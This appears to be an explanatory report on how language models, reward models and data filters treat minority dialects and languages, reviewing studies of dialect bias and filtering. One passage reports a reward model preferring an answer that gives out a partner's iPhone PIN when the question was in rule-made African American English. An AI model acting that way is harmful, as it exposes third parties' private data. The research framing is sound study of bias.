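# Preserving minority dialects, registers and languages when models learn from model-written text

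## What is a minority variety, and how can model-written text affect it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of a text, and can then draft, translate and answer questions. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, these programs have written a fast-growing share of the public web, and many people now run their own emails and essays through them. Some linguists and engineers expect this to wear away dialects, specialised ways of writing and languages with little text online, because newer models learn from what older models wrote and people may start to write like the software that edits their prose.

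### Varieties, dialects and registers

Linguists use the word *variety* for any form of a language associated with a particular group or setting. The term lets them avoid an old and mostly political dispute about which forms count as languages. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Scots, which is a variety whether it is considered a dialect of English or a separate language.

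A *dialect*, by their definition, depends on who is speaking. African American English (AAE), a dialect many Black Americans use, has its own grammatical rules. For example, *she be working* means that she works regularly, not that she is at work right now. A *register* depends on the occasion. A lawyer writes differently to a court than in a chat with a friend.

A dialect usually differs from the standard language in more than accent. In the dialect of Saarbrücken, a German city near the French border, a potato is a *Grumbier* rather than a *Kartoffel*, and a pavement is a *Troddwaa*, from the French *trottoir*. The articles and adjective endings also differ from those of Standard German, according to *Saar-Voice* (2026), which presents a collection of recordings of the dialect.

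A *standard variety* is the one that schools, publishers and governments treat as correct. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) point to social facts: people across regions regard it as the best form, reference works fix its rules, and institutions enforce them. Its grammar need not be better or more regular than that of neighbouring varieties. A variety's status can change. Linguists long saw Luxembourgish as a variety of German, but it has developed into a language of its own. Luxembourg established it in law in 1984, and it is now the national language (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026, *Variation is the Norm*).

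Some societies use one variety for formal purposes and another for daily life, which linguists call *diglossia*. Arabic is the largest case, with over 420 million speakers in 22 countries. *Almieyar* (2026), a test set for Arabic speech recognition, stresses that Modern Standard Arabic is not a mother tongue. Arabic speakers encounter it in news, schooling and official business, but speak a dialect with their families. In *Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026), a sample answer from an Arabic-centred model gives "how are you?" as *kayfa ḥāluka* in the standard, *izzayak* in Egyptian, *shlōnak* in Gulf and *kīf dāyir* in Moroccan Arabic. The dialects differ from the standard more than casual English differs from formal English. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a retrospective on twenty years of Arabic language software, warns against treating them as mere styles of the standard.

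A *minority variety* has little text or low prestige compared with a dominant one, however many people speak it. Basque is a minority language in Spain because few people there speak it. Cantonese has far more speakers but lower status than the dominant language in China. Pava, Mullaney and colleagues call such languages "minoritized" in *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?* A *low-resource language* has little usable digital text for training models. Welsh is an example, although it has good software tools thanks to government funding.

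### Why millions of speakers can leave little text

About 5.5 million people in Switzerland speak Swiss German, a group of dialects, but they mostly write in Standard German. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) treats writing down Swiss German speech as translation rather than transcription, because the dialects have no written standard. People do write the dialects in text messages and on social media, but they spell them in their own ways. *Machine Translation of Low-Resource Spoken Dialects* (2017) gives the example of the word for "small" (*kleine* in Standard German), which can appear as *chlyni*, *chliini*, *chline*, *chli* or *chlii*. A program that counts strings of letters treats these as five rare words rather than one common one. Private messages are also not on the public web, where model developers gather most of their text.

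Luxembourgish has an official spelling, last updated in 2019, but written Luxembourgish varies widely because schools do not teach that spelling systematically. Politics can have the same effect. Platzgummer and colleagues describe Kurdish as a chain of dialects with over 40 million speakers in several states, and report that competing spellings and systematic suppression have held back its digital use.

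Egypt has more than 100 million inhabitants and Iceland about 400,000, yet Egyptian Arabic has far less text than Icelandic in *FineWeb2*, a large public collection of web text (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025). The collection has 345 million words of Egyptian Arabic, 1.7 billion of Icelandic and 32.8 billion of Standard Arabic. Software assigned these labels, and it makes mistakes. If one percent of the words labelled Standard Arabic were really Egyptian, the Egyptian count would nearly double but still fall well short of the Icelandic one.

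Readers also can't tell from a word count which registers the words come from. The collection covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in 70% of them more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model that learns one of these languages from the collection learns it mainly from scripture or encyclopaedia articles.

### How a language model is made

Roughly once a month, the nonprofit Common Crawl saves a snapshot of the publicly accessible web. Developers turn these snapshots into training data in several steps, which Penedo and colleagues describe for FineWeb2. Their software extracts the main text from each page and drops sites on a blocklist. A language identification program then labels each document with a language. If it has no label for a variety, text in that variety is either labelled as another language or left out of the collection. The software then removes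 near-copies and applies quality filters, which check for things like repeated words or lines that end without punctuation. Each step can treat unusual writing as an error, so filtering can remove text from a minority variety that already has little of it.

In *pretraining*, the next step, the developer's software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps frequent words nearly whole and splits rare ones into many pieces. Platzgummer and colleagues show that one widely used model splits the English word *tokenization* in two, and its Irish equivalent *ionchomharthú* into five pieces that match no meaningful parts of the word. The model repeatedly guesses the next token, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. The model therefore gets most of its practice on forms that occur often. Grieve and colleagues conclude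 that every language model is a model of the variety its training text represents, even when nobody has identified that variety.

A pretrained model continues text but does not yet follow requests well, so developers train it further on example requests paired with good answers. People or other models then compare answers, and more training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers use a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, to train the first to produce higher-scoring ones. If the judges treat standard prose as better, the model will learn to write standard prose, even to users who wrote in another variety.

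### The training loop

Models learn from web text, which includes the output of earlier models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most careful estimate of how much of the web is affected in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026, used software to detect machine writing, and corrected statistically for its false alarms and misses. About 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

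Most of that growth came from small sites that few others link to, such as those of local businesses, clubs and individuals. Small sites are also likely to contain local ways of writing, though the study did not look at dialect.

The rate was 32.8% for English pages and 17.0% for pages without any English. The lower figure pools every language other than English, from Russian to Romansh, so it gives no rate for any one small language. It also rests on a single detector, so it is weak evidence that smaller languages are safer.

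These totals understate the AI-written share of the new text available to the next model, because the snapshots also include old pages. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI authorship in 35% of English pages in the July 2026 snapshot that carried a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they are not a random sample.

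Model-written text enters training data from the web, but developers also generate training text deliberately, including translations into languages that lack it. Training a model on earlier models' text, over one or more generations, is called *recursive training*. Many researchers fear that it removes rare forms first, which is one of several effects covered by the term *model collapse*.

The narrowing that tuning causes fits better as a stage inside the training loop than as a separate feedback loop, because whatever tuning removes from a model's output is also missing from the text the model adds to the web. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) counts it as a separate loop.

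### The writing loop

People also change what they write because an assistant has suggested it. Writing is the most common work task that people bring to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. An article from Harvard's D3 institute reports that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of those asked for changes to existing text, such as editing, critique or a summary. A variety is most exposed in these requests because the user's draft, unlike a letter the model writes from scratch, may well contain dialect to remove. If the writer accepts the assistant's smoother version, colleagues and customers who read it may take it as the normal way to write such things. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that this process reinforces itself, since models already favour common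 patterns and their output then shapes how users express themselves.

An assistant can reduce how much people write in a variety without changing any text written in it. If it works badly in Hakka, a Chinese language of Taiwan and elsewhere, a Hakka speaker filling in a form may use the dominant language instead. Chang (2026) describes this effect in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*. Because multilingual people often switch languages for good reasons, Chang sensibly blames the technology only when poor support causes someone to switch who would rather have continued in Hakka.

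### Where the loops join

The two loops meet when a writer accepts an assistant's corrections and posts the result, Common Crawl saves the page, and the next model learns from it. The saved page contains the standard form, which looks like the writer's own choice, and no trace of the dialect word it replaced.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, put this into equations. They describe a writer's style as a set of proportions, and one proportion is enough to show the idea: how often the writer picks a dialect word where a standard one would also do. Call it *p*, call the writer's own preferred rate *r*, and call the model's rate *q*. At each step the writer moves part of the way towards a compromise:

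new *p* = (1 − α)*p* + α[(1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*]

Here α is the speed of adaptation and λ the pressure to conform, from 0 (ignore the model) to 1 (copy it). Developers then retrain the model on what everyone wrote:

new *q* = β*q* + (1 − β) × (average of all the new *p*)

where β is the part of its old style that the model keeps.

Suppose 5% of writers would always choose the dialect word and the rest never would, and set λ at one half for everybody. If the model never uses the dialect word and never changes, the dialect writers' use of it falls from 100% to 50% under the equations. If developers keep retraining the model, its use of the word settles at 5%, the dialect writers' at 52.5% and the other writers' at 2.5%. The gap between the groups is 50 points either way. The paper's most surprising result is that, under equal pressure, retraining changes the shared norm but not the differences between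 people, which shrink because of the pressure to conform.

Assuming equal pressure is optimistic, because dialect writers may have more to gain from sounding standard. If their λ is 0.8 and everyone else's is 0.2, the model settles at 1.3%, far below the dialect writers' share of the population, and the dialect writers end at about 21%.

These results follow from assumptions rather than observations, and the paper's simulations use invented data. The equations also leave out two effects that would probably make things worse for a minority variety. They treat the model as reproducing the average of its training text exactly, with no filtering and no loss of rare forms, and they hold *r* constant, although people get their preferences partly from what they read. One hopeful result is that assistants that adapt to each writer can keep writers different from one another.

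### Three kinds of loss

A dialect can be lost from a model, from the written record or among its speakers, and each kind of loss needs its own evidence.

A model has lost a variety when it can no longer understand it, or writes something else when asked for it. Researchers can test for this by giving the model tasks in the variety and having speakers, or software that recognises the variety, judge the answers. Romansh, a national language of Switzerland, has six varieties. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the previous version of Apertus, a Swiss open model, translated from German into Romansh better than comparable models but did not reliably keep to the particular variety. A score for Romansh as a whole would have hidden this problem. Showing loss also requires a comparison with an earlier model, or with an otherwise identical model trained only on human text, because a model that does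 poorly may never have learned the variety.

Loss in the written record is harder to define, because old texts do not disappear. However, the amount of new text people write in the variety, its share of all new text, or the range of forms within it can shrink. Researchers could look for these changes in dated samples of new writing over several years, measuring how many documents are in the variety, how many different words and spellings they contain, and how often its characteristic words and constructions appear. They would need to count human and machine text separately, since machine translation can add to the record of a language while narrowing the range of forms in it. Chang uses a distinction from earlier work on languages online between digital heritage, meaning material that survives in an archive, and digital vitality, meaning that people communicate in the language. Latin, for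 example, has digital heritage but no native speakers. FineWeb2 contains 715 million words labelled as Latin, twice as many as for Egyptian Arabic.

Speakers usually stop using a variety in one part of life at a time. They switch to the dominant language first at school or work, and the decisive change comes when parents stop passing the variety on to their children. Surveys and censuses that ask what people speak at home, with their children and at work can show this shift, but the number of speakers alone can mislead. Lutgen and colleagues report that Luxembourgish is gaining speakers but still losing ground in Luxembourg because so many residents come from abroad.

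How well models handle a variety, how much is written in it and how much people speak it can change independently. A model can handle African American English (AAE) badly without anyone speaking it less, and Swiss German thrives in conversation although little is written in it. It is hardest to show that models caused a decline in speaking, because such declines have many causes, most of them older than the technology. Studies of the shift away from Hakka, for example, were published in 2016 and 2018, years before ChatGPT. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would have to follow similar speakers whose assistants work better or worse in their language and see who switches to another. Chang proposes a similar test as a hypothesis for others to take up.

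## How well do models handle minority varieties now?

Language models can follow many minority varieties, but they make more mistakes in them than in the standard variety. They also tend to associate people who write in minority varieties with worse traits. Researchers often call both problems "dialect bias", although a model can improve on one without improving on the other. Most of the evidence concerns African American English (AAE), and smaller studies cover Arabic, Bengali and Nigerian varieties.

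### How models judge the writer

Sociolinguists have long measured attitudes to dialects with the *matched guise* technique. Listeners hear recordings in two dialects, often from the same speaker, and rate the speaker's character. If the ratings differ, the dialect is the likely reason. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* the same year) adapts the technique to language models.

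Their method, *matched guise probing*, starts from pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as *I be so happy when I wake up* in AAE and *I am so happy when I wake up* in standard English. The researchers put each text into a prompt like *A person who says "..." tends to be* and record how probable the model finds various next words, such as *lazy* or *intelligent*. The prompt never mentions race. For each word they then compute

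association with AAE = average over all pairs of log [P(word | AAE text) / P(word | standard text)]

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. If a model gives *lazy* a probability of 2% after the AAE text and 1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The words GPT-4 linked most strongly with writers of African American English (AAE) were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant*. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top words included *passionate*, *intelligent* and *brilliant*. Across the models, the associations with AAE were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in American studies since 1933.

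The models also matched AAE writers with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and writers of standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant who had committed murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the absolute rates mean little, but the difference between the two varieties is informative.

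Larger models predicted African American English text better than smaller ones but showed stronger prejudice against its writers. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 when asked directly, but its associations with the dialect did not change significantly.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini) to rate paired standard and dialect versions of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When a model rated each tweet separately, it rated the standard version more favorably on nearly every trait, mostly by small to moderate margins. The gaps were widest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which describe the writing as much as the writer, and narrowest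 for determination.

The gaps usually widened when the model rated both versions in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half on average, measured relative to how much the gap varied from pair to pair. This could matter in hiring, where a program that ranks applicants has to compare them. However, the increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama. The test is also an extreme case, because the two tweets have the same meaning and differ only in wording, while real applicants differ in many other ways.

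Naming the dialects in the side-by-side prompt made the gaps even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models behaved better when race was explicit. Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by training Llama to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but it widened several others.

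Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied matched guise probing to ten open-weight models. They used 260 sentences in standard American English, African American English (AAE), Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and measured how the models described each writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after AAE than after standard American English, and about 13% more probable after Pidgin. The stereotypes also differed. For neighbours, the word that rose most in probability was *shady* after AAE and *foreign* after Pidgin.

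These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji ran the same test on trivial differences, such as liking red rather than blue, and the dialect effects were only modestly larger. After Pidgin text, the models also raised the probabilities of *loud* and *quiet* for roommates by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype.

Nigerian Standard English fared better than the American standard, with negative adjectives becoming less probable in all three roles. Since Pidgin comes from the same country, prestige seems to matter as well as origin. The paper also claims that models penalise writers of Nigerian Standard English as neighbours and roommates, but its numbers do not support this because the claim rests on an average of positive and negative adjectives, which counts a drop in negative adjectives as a penalty.

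### How often models get the answer wrong

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured models' accuracy on 1,200 questions in maths, logic, programming and planning, each in standard English and in a version reworded by AAE speakers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Standard English | AAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 |
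| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-3, larger version | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 |

Every model did worse on questions in African American English (AAE) than on standard questions. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the standard questions wrong and 12.0% of the AAE ones, about a third more errors. Larger models do not reliably have a smaller gap, since the larger Qwen model's accuracy fell more than the smaller one's.

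Unusual spelling alone probably does not explain the loss. In a separate test on nine smaller models, Yang corrupted the standard questions by randomly deleting, inserting or replacing letters, or by scrambling the capitals. This lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for AAE.

Differences of this kind also exist within what software treats as a single dialect. In language technology, "Egyptian Arabic" usually means the speech of educated Cairenes. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (Eida, Dolan and colleagues, 2026) compared Cairo speech with Sa'idi, the second most spoken dialect in Egypt, which many Egyptians look down on as rural. The researchers replaced Sa'idi features in sentences from a Sa'idi collection, usually one at a time, with the Cairo equivalent. They also made a version with a meaningless form in the same place.

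Four of the five models gave the Cairo version the highest probability in around 80% of cases, although the rest of the sentence was in Sa'idi. Llama did so about half the time. When the Cairo version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one about 90% of the time, so the models recognise Sa'idi as Arabic.

This preference had a modest effect on accuracy. A single Sa'idi feature lowered three small models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at most 1.7 points, and two or more features lowered it by between 0.8 and 3.9 points. Only Jais-2, an Arabic-centred model, consistently showed a statistically significant loss.

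Eida and colleagues also report that one model, NileChat, gave wrong answers to 36% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairo Arabic when they contained several Sa'idi features. But it also gave wrong answers in Cairo Arabic to 33% of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi, so most of the 36% reflects how easily the model changes its answers.

The differences between Bengali dialects look larger. *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias* (Sami, Sumit and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 questions in standard Bengali and nine regional dialects. A model drafted most of the translations, and native speakers of each dialect corrected them. Nineteen open-weight models answered in standard Bengali. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 10 by comparing it with the answer to the standard Bengali version of the question, and people rechecked the low-confidence scores.

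The average score was 7.68 for the Tangail dialect, which is close to standard Bengali, and 5.44 for the Chittagong dialect, which is far from it. Larger models were again not reliably better. On Chittagong questions, the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored 5.12 and the 20-billion version scored 8.32.

Some of the shortfall from 10 may have nothing to do with dialect, because a model's answers to the same question vary between attempts. The scoring also misses some failures, since a model that is equally wrong in both varieties loses no points. Neither problem explains why Chittagong does so much worse than Tangail.

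### Where the accuracy gap comes from

Yang looked for the source of the AAE gap by following paired texts through the steps of building a model, starting with the tokenizer. A tokenizer may keep *building* as a single token but split the rarer *buildin* into several. Across seven tokenizers, AAE needed on average about seven more tokens per hundred words than standard English. Versions of Indian and Singaporean English generated by rules needed fewer tokens than standard English, so non-standard varieties don't always need more.

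If awkward token splits caused the errors, removing them should shrink the accuracy gap. Yang tested this by feeding nine models the questions one character at a time, so that neither *building* nor *buildin* reached the model as a familiar whole word. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. A simple classifier could also still identify the question's variety from each model's internal state just before the model answered. It was right at least 86% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The dialect therefore affects the model's processing even when the tokenizer treats both versions alike.

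This does not fully rule out the tokenizer as a cause. Yang switched to characters only after the models had been trained on text split by an ordinary tokenizer. Poor splits during training may have left the models with a weaker grasp of AAE. Testing this would require training a model on characters from the start.

During pretraining, the training procedure calculates a *gradient* for each text, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each of the model's internal numbers. Yang compared gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. Gradients for the African American English (AAE) and standard versions of the same question had a similarity of only 0.35, while those for two unrelated questions in standard English had a similarity of 0.57. Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard question produced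 a similarity of 0.36, almost the same as rewriting it in AAE.

Yang interprets this as evidence that models have more difficulty learning from the same content when it is written in dialect. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the unrelated questions came from the same test and shared its format and formal style. A gradient also depends on every feature of a text, including its grammar, and a model that learns AAE should adjust to AAE grammar.

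All nine models predicted AAE less well than standard English, by an average of 0.56 on the logarithmic scale that training uses. This means that, on average, they gave the actual next token roughly 43% less probability in AAE, most likely because AAE is scarce in their training text. Yang trained no models, so these results identify differences at each step but not how much each one contributes to the wrong answers.

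### Whether the test sentences are real dialect

Many of these studies use the same sentences. Hofmann and colleagues took their paired texts from a set of 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had rewritten in standard English. Kondapally and colleagues used the whole set, Abdullah and Orji drew their 260 sentences from it, and Yang used it for some of the tokenizer tests. Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies with independent samples would be.

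*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that nobody should use this set for matched guise probing. The instructions to the crowd workers included changes to vocabulary and formality, so the casual AAE tweet and the standard English sentence in each pair may differ in register as well as dialect. A model that rates the standard version as more sophisticated may partly be responding to the difference in register.

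This objection weakens the older results but doesn't refute them. Hofmann and colleagues also tested eight individual features, including habitual *be* and the future marker *finna*, and each evoked the stereotypes. Texts with more AAE features evoked stronger ones. They got broadly similar results with real tweets in both varieties that were not translations of each other. However, people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics, so no single design removes both problems.

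Other test sets use rules to turn standard English into dialect. One set of rules changes *What is my partner's iPhone PIN?* into *What my partner iPhone PIN?* Such rules can test whether a model reacts to a particular grammatical feature, since everything else stays the same. They can't show how a model responds to real speakers, who choose different words, combine features in their own ways and leave many of them out in some situations. When AAE-speaking linguistics students judged the output of one set of rules that imitates pronunciation in spelling, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

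The Arabic questions and the Nigerian sentences have similar weaknesses. Eida and colleagues inserted Sa'idi features by automatic replacement and then checked the results by hand. Abdullah and Orji had a language model write the Nigerian versions, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. Their results for Pidgin therefore show how models respond to Pidgin written by a model.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six open-weight models, given the start of a sentence in African American English (AAE), prefer an AAE or a standard English ending. The sentences came from 17,479 tweets by accounts that earlier researchers had identified as probably African American. Google's Gemini translated each tweet into standard English, and three native AAE speakers checked a sample of 2,000. After *But I ain't doing no dishes*, five of the six models chose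 *I'm going to stay in my room* over *Imma stay in my room*.

Overall, all six models leaned towards standard endings even after a beginning in African American English (AAE). This preference was strongest for negative concord, the use of several negative words for one negation, as in *ain't nobody*. The models also often misclassified the tone of tweets. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of tweets got a different label (positive, negative or neutral) in AAE than in standard English.

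This design has its own weakness. A model wrote all the standard versions, and language models may predict another model's clean prose more easily than a person's tweet in any dialect. Tweets by speakers of standard English, cleaned up by Gemini in the same way, would make a good control.

### What reward models prefer

The choice of test sentences matters most for reward models, which score answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 of them in *Rejected Dialects*. They first used rules to turn a standard set of questions and answers into African American English (AAE), and checked how often each model still picked the answer marked as better. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. In one case, a reward model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when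 the same question was in rule-made AAE.

The researchers then compared scores for AAE and standard versions of the same answer. All 17 reward models scored the standard version higher, in most cases by a wide margin. When they repeated the comparison with texts that people had written in both varieties, mostly the paired tweets described above, only six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

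The rules may have created the bias, but the two tests also used different kinds of text. The first used answers from a chat assistant, and the second used tweets without any question. A reward model may penalise dialect in an assistant's answer and accept it in a tweet. Mire and colleagues had no AAE answers written by real speakers, so we cannot tell the two explanations apart from their data.

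*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier work that found rule-made AAE understates the effects of real dialect, but in this case it seems to have exaggerated them. The error evidently has no predictable direction that researchers could correct for.

Yang tested ten newer reward models by having each score the same correct answer twice, once after a question in standard English and once after the AAE version. Five gave the answer a higher score after standard English, three gave it a higher score after AAE, and two showed no significant difference. On average, the models slightly favoured standard English in programming questions and AAE in logic and planning questions.

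Yang also had the reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored higher than tokens that appeared only in the standard texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. So reward models can favour isolated dialect words but still penalise whole questions in AAE.

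The result for isolated words probably arose because the standard words came partly from maths and programming questions, and a word like *Calculate* is a poor answer to the test question in any dialect. The scores for whole questions are better evidence of how a reward model treats AAE in use.

### From reward models to the next generation

Developers use reward models to choose between possible answers to the same question. If a reward model takes half a point off every answer to a question in African American English, the best answer still scores highest, so the bias has little effect on what the language model learns to write. Yang mostly measured this kind of bias, because the dialect was in the question and the answer never changed.

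If a reward model scores an answer in African American English (AAE) below the same answer in standard English, training makes AAE answers rarer, which is a serious problem for the variety's survival. Mire and colleagues report that the reward models they tested steered conversations towards standard English even when the user wrote in AAE.

A small preference can build up over several generations of models. For example, if a pretrained model answers AAE questions in AAE 20% of the time, its odds of using AAE are 1 to 4. If training with a reward model cuts those odds to a third, they become 1 to 12, or about 8%. If a second model then learns to answer AAE questions from the first one's output, and its developers use the same reward model, the odds fall to 1 to 36, or under 3%. Real developers mix in other text, but the example shows how a scoring bias against AAE can affect later models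 as well, whereas a model that misunderstands AAE gives one user a bad answer.

A model that prefers standard English may still be able to write AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* recorded the internal states of six models for AAE and standard versions of the same text and averaged the difference. Adding this difference to a model's internal states as it ran shifted its preferences towards AAE endings after AAE beginnings and largely preserved its standard English. The shift was about twice as large as with the best alternative tested. The models were not retrained, so they must already have held much of the relevant knowledge. The paper measured which of two existing endings a model preferred, though, which is easier than writing good AAE from scratch.

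These studies did not measure how quickly reward models push AAE out of model-written text. Mire and colleagues, like Yang, scored existing texts but did not train a model with the scores. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model that scores both varieties equally, and have AAE speakers count how often each copy answers in AAE.

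## What do data filters and language detectors remove?

Developers discard most web text before training a model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filtering recipe for DCLM-Baseline, an English training collection, to a random sample of Common Crawl and kept 2.1% of the text. The English filter alone removed nearly three quarters of the sample. Much of the removed text is boilerplate, code or pornography that few developers want a model to learn, but some is in minority varieties.

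### Block lists

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. C4, an English collection used to train the T5 models, starts from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and leaves out every page that contains a word from a public list of obscenities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021) published the collection with and without this filter. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but 21% of the words, presumably because a long page is more likely to contain a banned word.

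Dodge and colleagues found that the list disproportionately removed text in AAE and text about LGBTQ people. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) report that software labelled 447,032 pages as AAE before the list was applied, and that 280,604 of them remained afterwards. The list therefore removed 37% of these pages, almost five times the rate for all pages. Rap lyrics explain only part of this. About 15% of the labelled pages shared wording with hip hop lyrics before filtering and 12% afterwards, so the list also removed about a third of the labelled pages without such wording.

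The list also reduced some grammatical features more than others. Deas and colleagues used a program that recognises 17 grammatical features of AAE and found that all 17 became rarer. The most common feature in the version without the list was a missing *is* or *are*, as in *he running*, but this was far less prominent in C4 itself. A word list does not detect grammar, so pages with this feature must have contained banned words more often than other AAE pages. Speakers from different regions and social classes use these features to different degrees, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the list may affect some groups of AAE speakers more than others.

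### Filters that look for "good" text

Other filters score a whole page by how closely it resembles text that developers already trust. The developer trains a small classifier to tell samples of Wikipedia, books and news from a random sample of web pages, then gives higher scores to pages that the classifier rates as more likely to belong to the trusted group. OpenAI used such a filter for GPT-3.

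Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, using *I*, *we* or *you* lowered the score by 5 points out of 100, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food. The scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes. Student journalism is probably close to standard English in most places, so this experiment mainly shows that the filter favors certain topics and an impersonal register.

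*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined whose websites filters drop. It took 10.3 million sites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's occupation, interests and location from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. When a filter modelled on GPT-3's removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, it removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. News correspondents had the largest share of pages in the top tenth, at 38%. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five classifiers of this kind. Most of these differences come from topic, because a classifier trained on Wikipedia and news gives high scores to pages on the subjects those sources cover.

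Lucy and colleagues found that one set of filtering rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals', partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. They had expected the reverse, since organisations can afford editors. The result is mildly good news for dialects, which people are more likely to use on a personal site than on a company's. However, the study included only pages that software had already judged more likely than not to be English, so it missed any dialect pages that the software did not recognise as English.

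### African American English in twelve collections

Deas and colleagues looked for AAE in twelve English collections that developers use for pretraining. They used a classifier, built from tweets, that estimates how closely a text resembles the language of African American users. They searched eight collections in full and a 250-gigabyte sample of each of the other four. The table shows how much of each collection the classifier labelled AAE.

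| Collection | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without the block list | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama (first version) | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has the highest AAE share because its makers filtered it very little and intended users to filter it themselves. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rates as educational, which cut the AAE share by a factor of about thirty. The RedPajama-v2 figure is rough, with a margin of error of ±0.09 percentage points, and the document counts given alongside it imply a share of 0.39%.

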